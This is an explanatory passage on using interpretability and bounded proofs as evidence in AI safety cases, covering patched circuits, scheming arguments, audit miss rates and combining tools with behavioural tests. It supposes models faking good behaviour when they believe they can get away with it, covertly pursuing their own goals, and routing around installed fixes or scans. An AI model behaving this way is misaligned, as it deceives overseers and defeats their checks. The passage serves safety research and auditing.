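Neel Somani, an independent researcher, proposes giving up on proving that a whole model is safe and treating models more like faulty software. Engineers would find the mechanism behind a fault, change it, and prove that, on a stated set of inputs, the change works and doesn't damage the model's other behavior. Programmers can sometimes prove that a patch fixes a particular flaw in a large program, even though they can't prove that the whole program is free of faults.

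Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tested how far such proofs can go in a model about the size of GPT-2. The task was to end a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For a circuit with three connections and a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, a program that checks logical statements proved four things:

- The circuit always chose the same mark as a simple reference program.
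- Irrelevant changes to the prompt never affected the choice.
- Each connection was necessary for at least some prompts.
- No sufficiently small change to the circuit's final activation could alter the choice.

Anyone could check the first point by running all 1,280 prompts. The last is a bigger achievement, because it covers infinitely many possible changes.

But to get this circuit, Somani replaced some attention heads with short programs, removed a normalization step that made proofs difficult, and adjusted the result. He made these changes because the circuits he found in a trained model were repeatedly almost right but made mistakes on prompts outside the data used to find them. On a nearly identical task with brackets, the only exact circuit he found needed all 144 attention heads.

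In one of his smaller experiments, Somani installed a program in a tiny model and retrained it. The model then gave the right answers, but it could do so without the program. An engineer who replaced a dangerous mechanism might likewise see good behavior while the model bypassed the replacement. Somani then restricted the training so that it could not create new ways around the program, and measured any that already existed.

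Bounded certificates suit repairs because engineers already know some of the inputs that cause the fault. They offer much less protection against a hidden flaw, since the inputs that trigger it may be ones nobody thought to include.

### The place of interpretability in safety cases

A safety case can combine several arguments, and *Safety Cases* (2024) rates the kinds that developers might use. It rates arguments from interpretability "weak - moderate" for practicality and "moderate" for the strongest support they could eventually provide. Arguments that rely on an AI reasoning in readable text get "strong" on the second measure.

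In one of the interpretability arguments, researchers would look for an internal variable that represents the model's belief about whether it could get away with misbehaving, then turn that variable up and watch how the model behaves. If it then behaved badly, it had probably been faking good behavior. If its behavior didn't change, the model might be safe, or the researchers' method might have been too coarse to find the relevant reasoning.

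*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches arguments that a model is not scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own). All of them rely on several assumptions, and the paper acknowledges that scientists have not agreed on what evidence would validate those assumptions.

Companies have gone ahead without such agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that all its recent system cards featured evidence from interpretability. It had also tested its arguments about alignment on models deliberately given problems, though less extensively than intended. It retired the goal that included this work while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. The shortfall in testing is significant because these tests are the main way to learn how often an audit would miss something.

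Anthropic does not claim to have certified its models. The roadmap's February 2026 assessment put the risk of catastrophic sabotage at "very low (though not negligible)", based on alignment assessments and monitoring together. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low".

Barrett and colleagues suggest a way to keep the gaps in such a case visible. The decision-maker lists everything in the case that they don't fully understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. The researchers worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them.

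Suppose a safety case includes a report that an NLA found no sign of deception, but the person deciding whether to release the model doesn't know how often the NLA misses deception. This does no harm if the release would be justified without the NLA result. If the decision depends on that result, Barrett and colleagues would have the person find out the miss rate, find good grounds to rely on someone who understands it, or not decide.

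### Combining partial evidence with behavioral tests

Nanda recommends using interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. How much it adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the others. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a flaw, and behavioral tests and an interpretability tool each catch 60% of flaws. A clean result from the behavioral tests reduces the chance of a flaw to about 4.3%. If the tool's misses are independent of the tests' misses, only 16% of flaws get past both, and a second clean result reduces the chance to about 1.7%. If both miss exactly the same flaws, the chance stays at about 4.3%.

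A company therefore needs to know how sensitive the tool is to flaws that behavioral tests have missed. Researchers can estimate this by planting flaws, discarding those that ordinary testing exposes, and running the tool on the rest. AuditBench's results are discouraging, because no tool did much better than ordinary chat on the models that were hardest to question. Auditors could reduce the overlap between the tool and behavioral tests by running an NLA on a random sample of ordinary-looking transcripts as well as on odd ones.

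Under the earlier assumptions about harm, a company needs the chance of a flaw to be below 0.5%. If behavioral tests catch 60% of flaws, the interpretability tool would have to catch about 89% of the flaws they miss. No published experiment comes close to showing that a tool can do this for a large model.

A company can also reduce the harm a flawed model would do by limiting access and monitoring use closely. If releasing a flawed model would then do only 20 times as much harm as holding back a sound one, the threshold would rise to about 4.8%, and one clean result at 60% sensitivity would be just enough. Partial evidence can therefore justify a restricted release, provided the estimates of sensitivity and harm are honest and the company can withdraw the model. It doesn't justify removing the restrictions.

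The combination also works only while the tool remains independent of training. Amodei recommends treating interpretability like a hidden exam. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the tool's results, and should not use them too many times to guide changes in training. If a company scanned a model, retrained it and scanned again until nothing turned up, it might have removed the flaws, or it might have selected a model whose flaws the scan can't detect.
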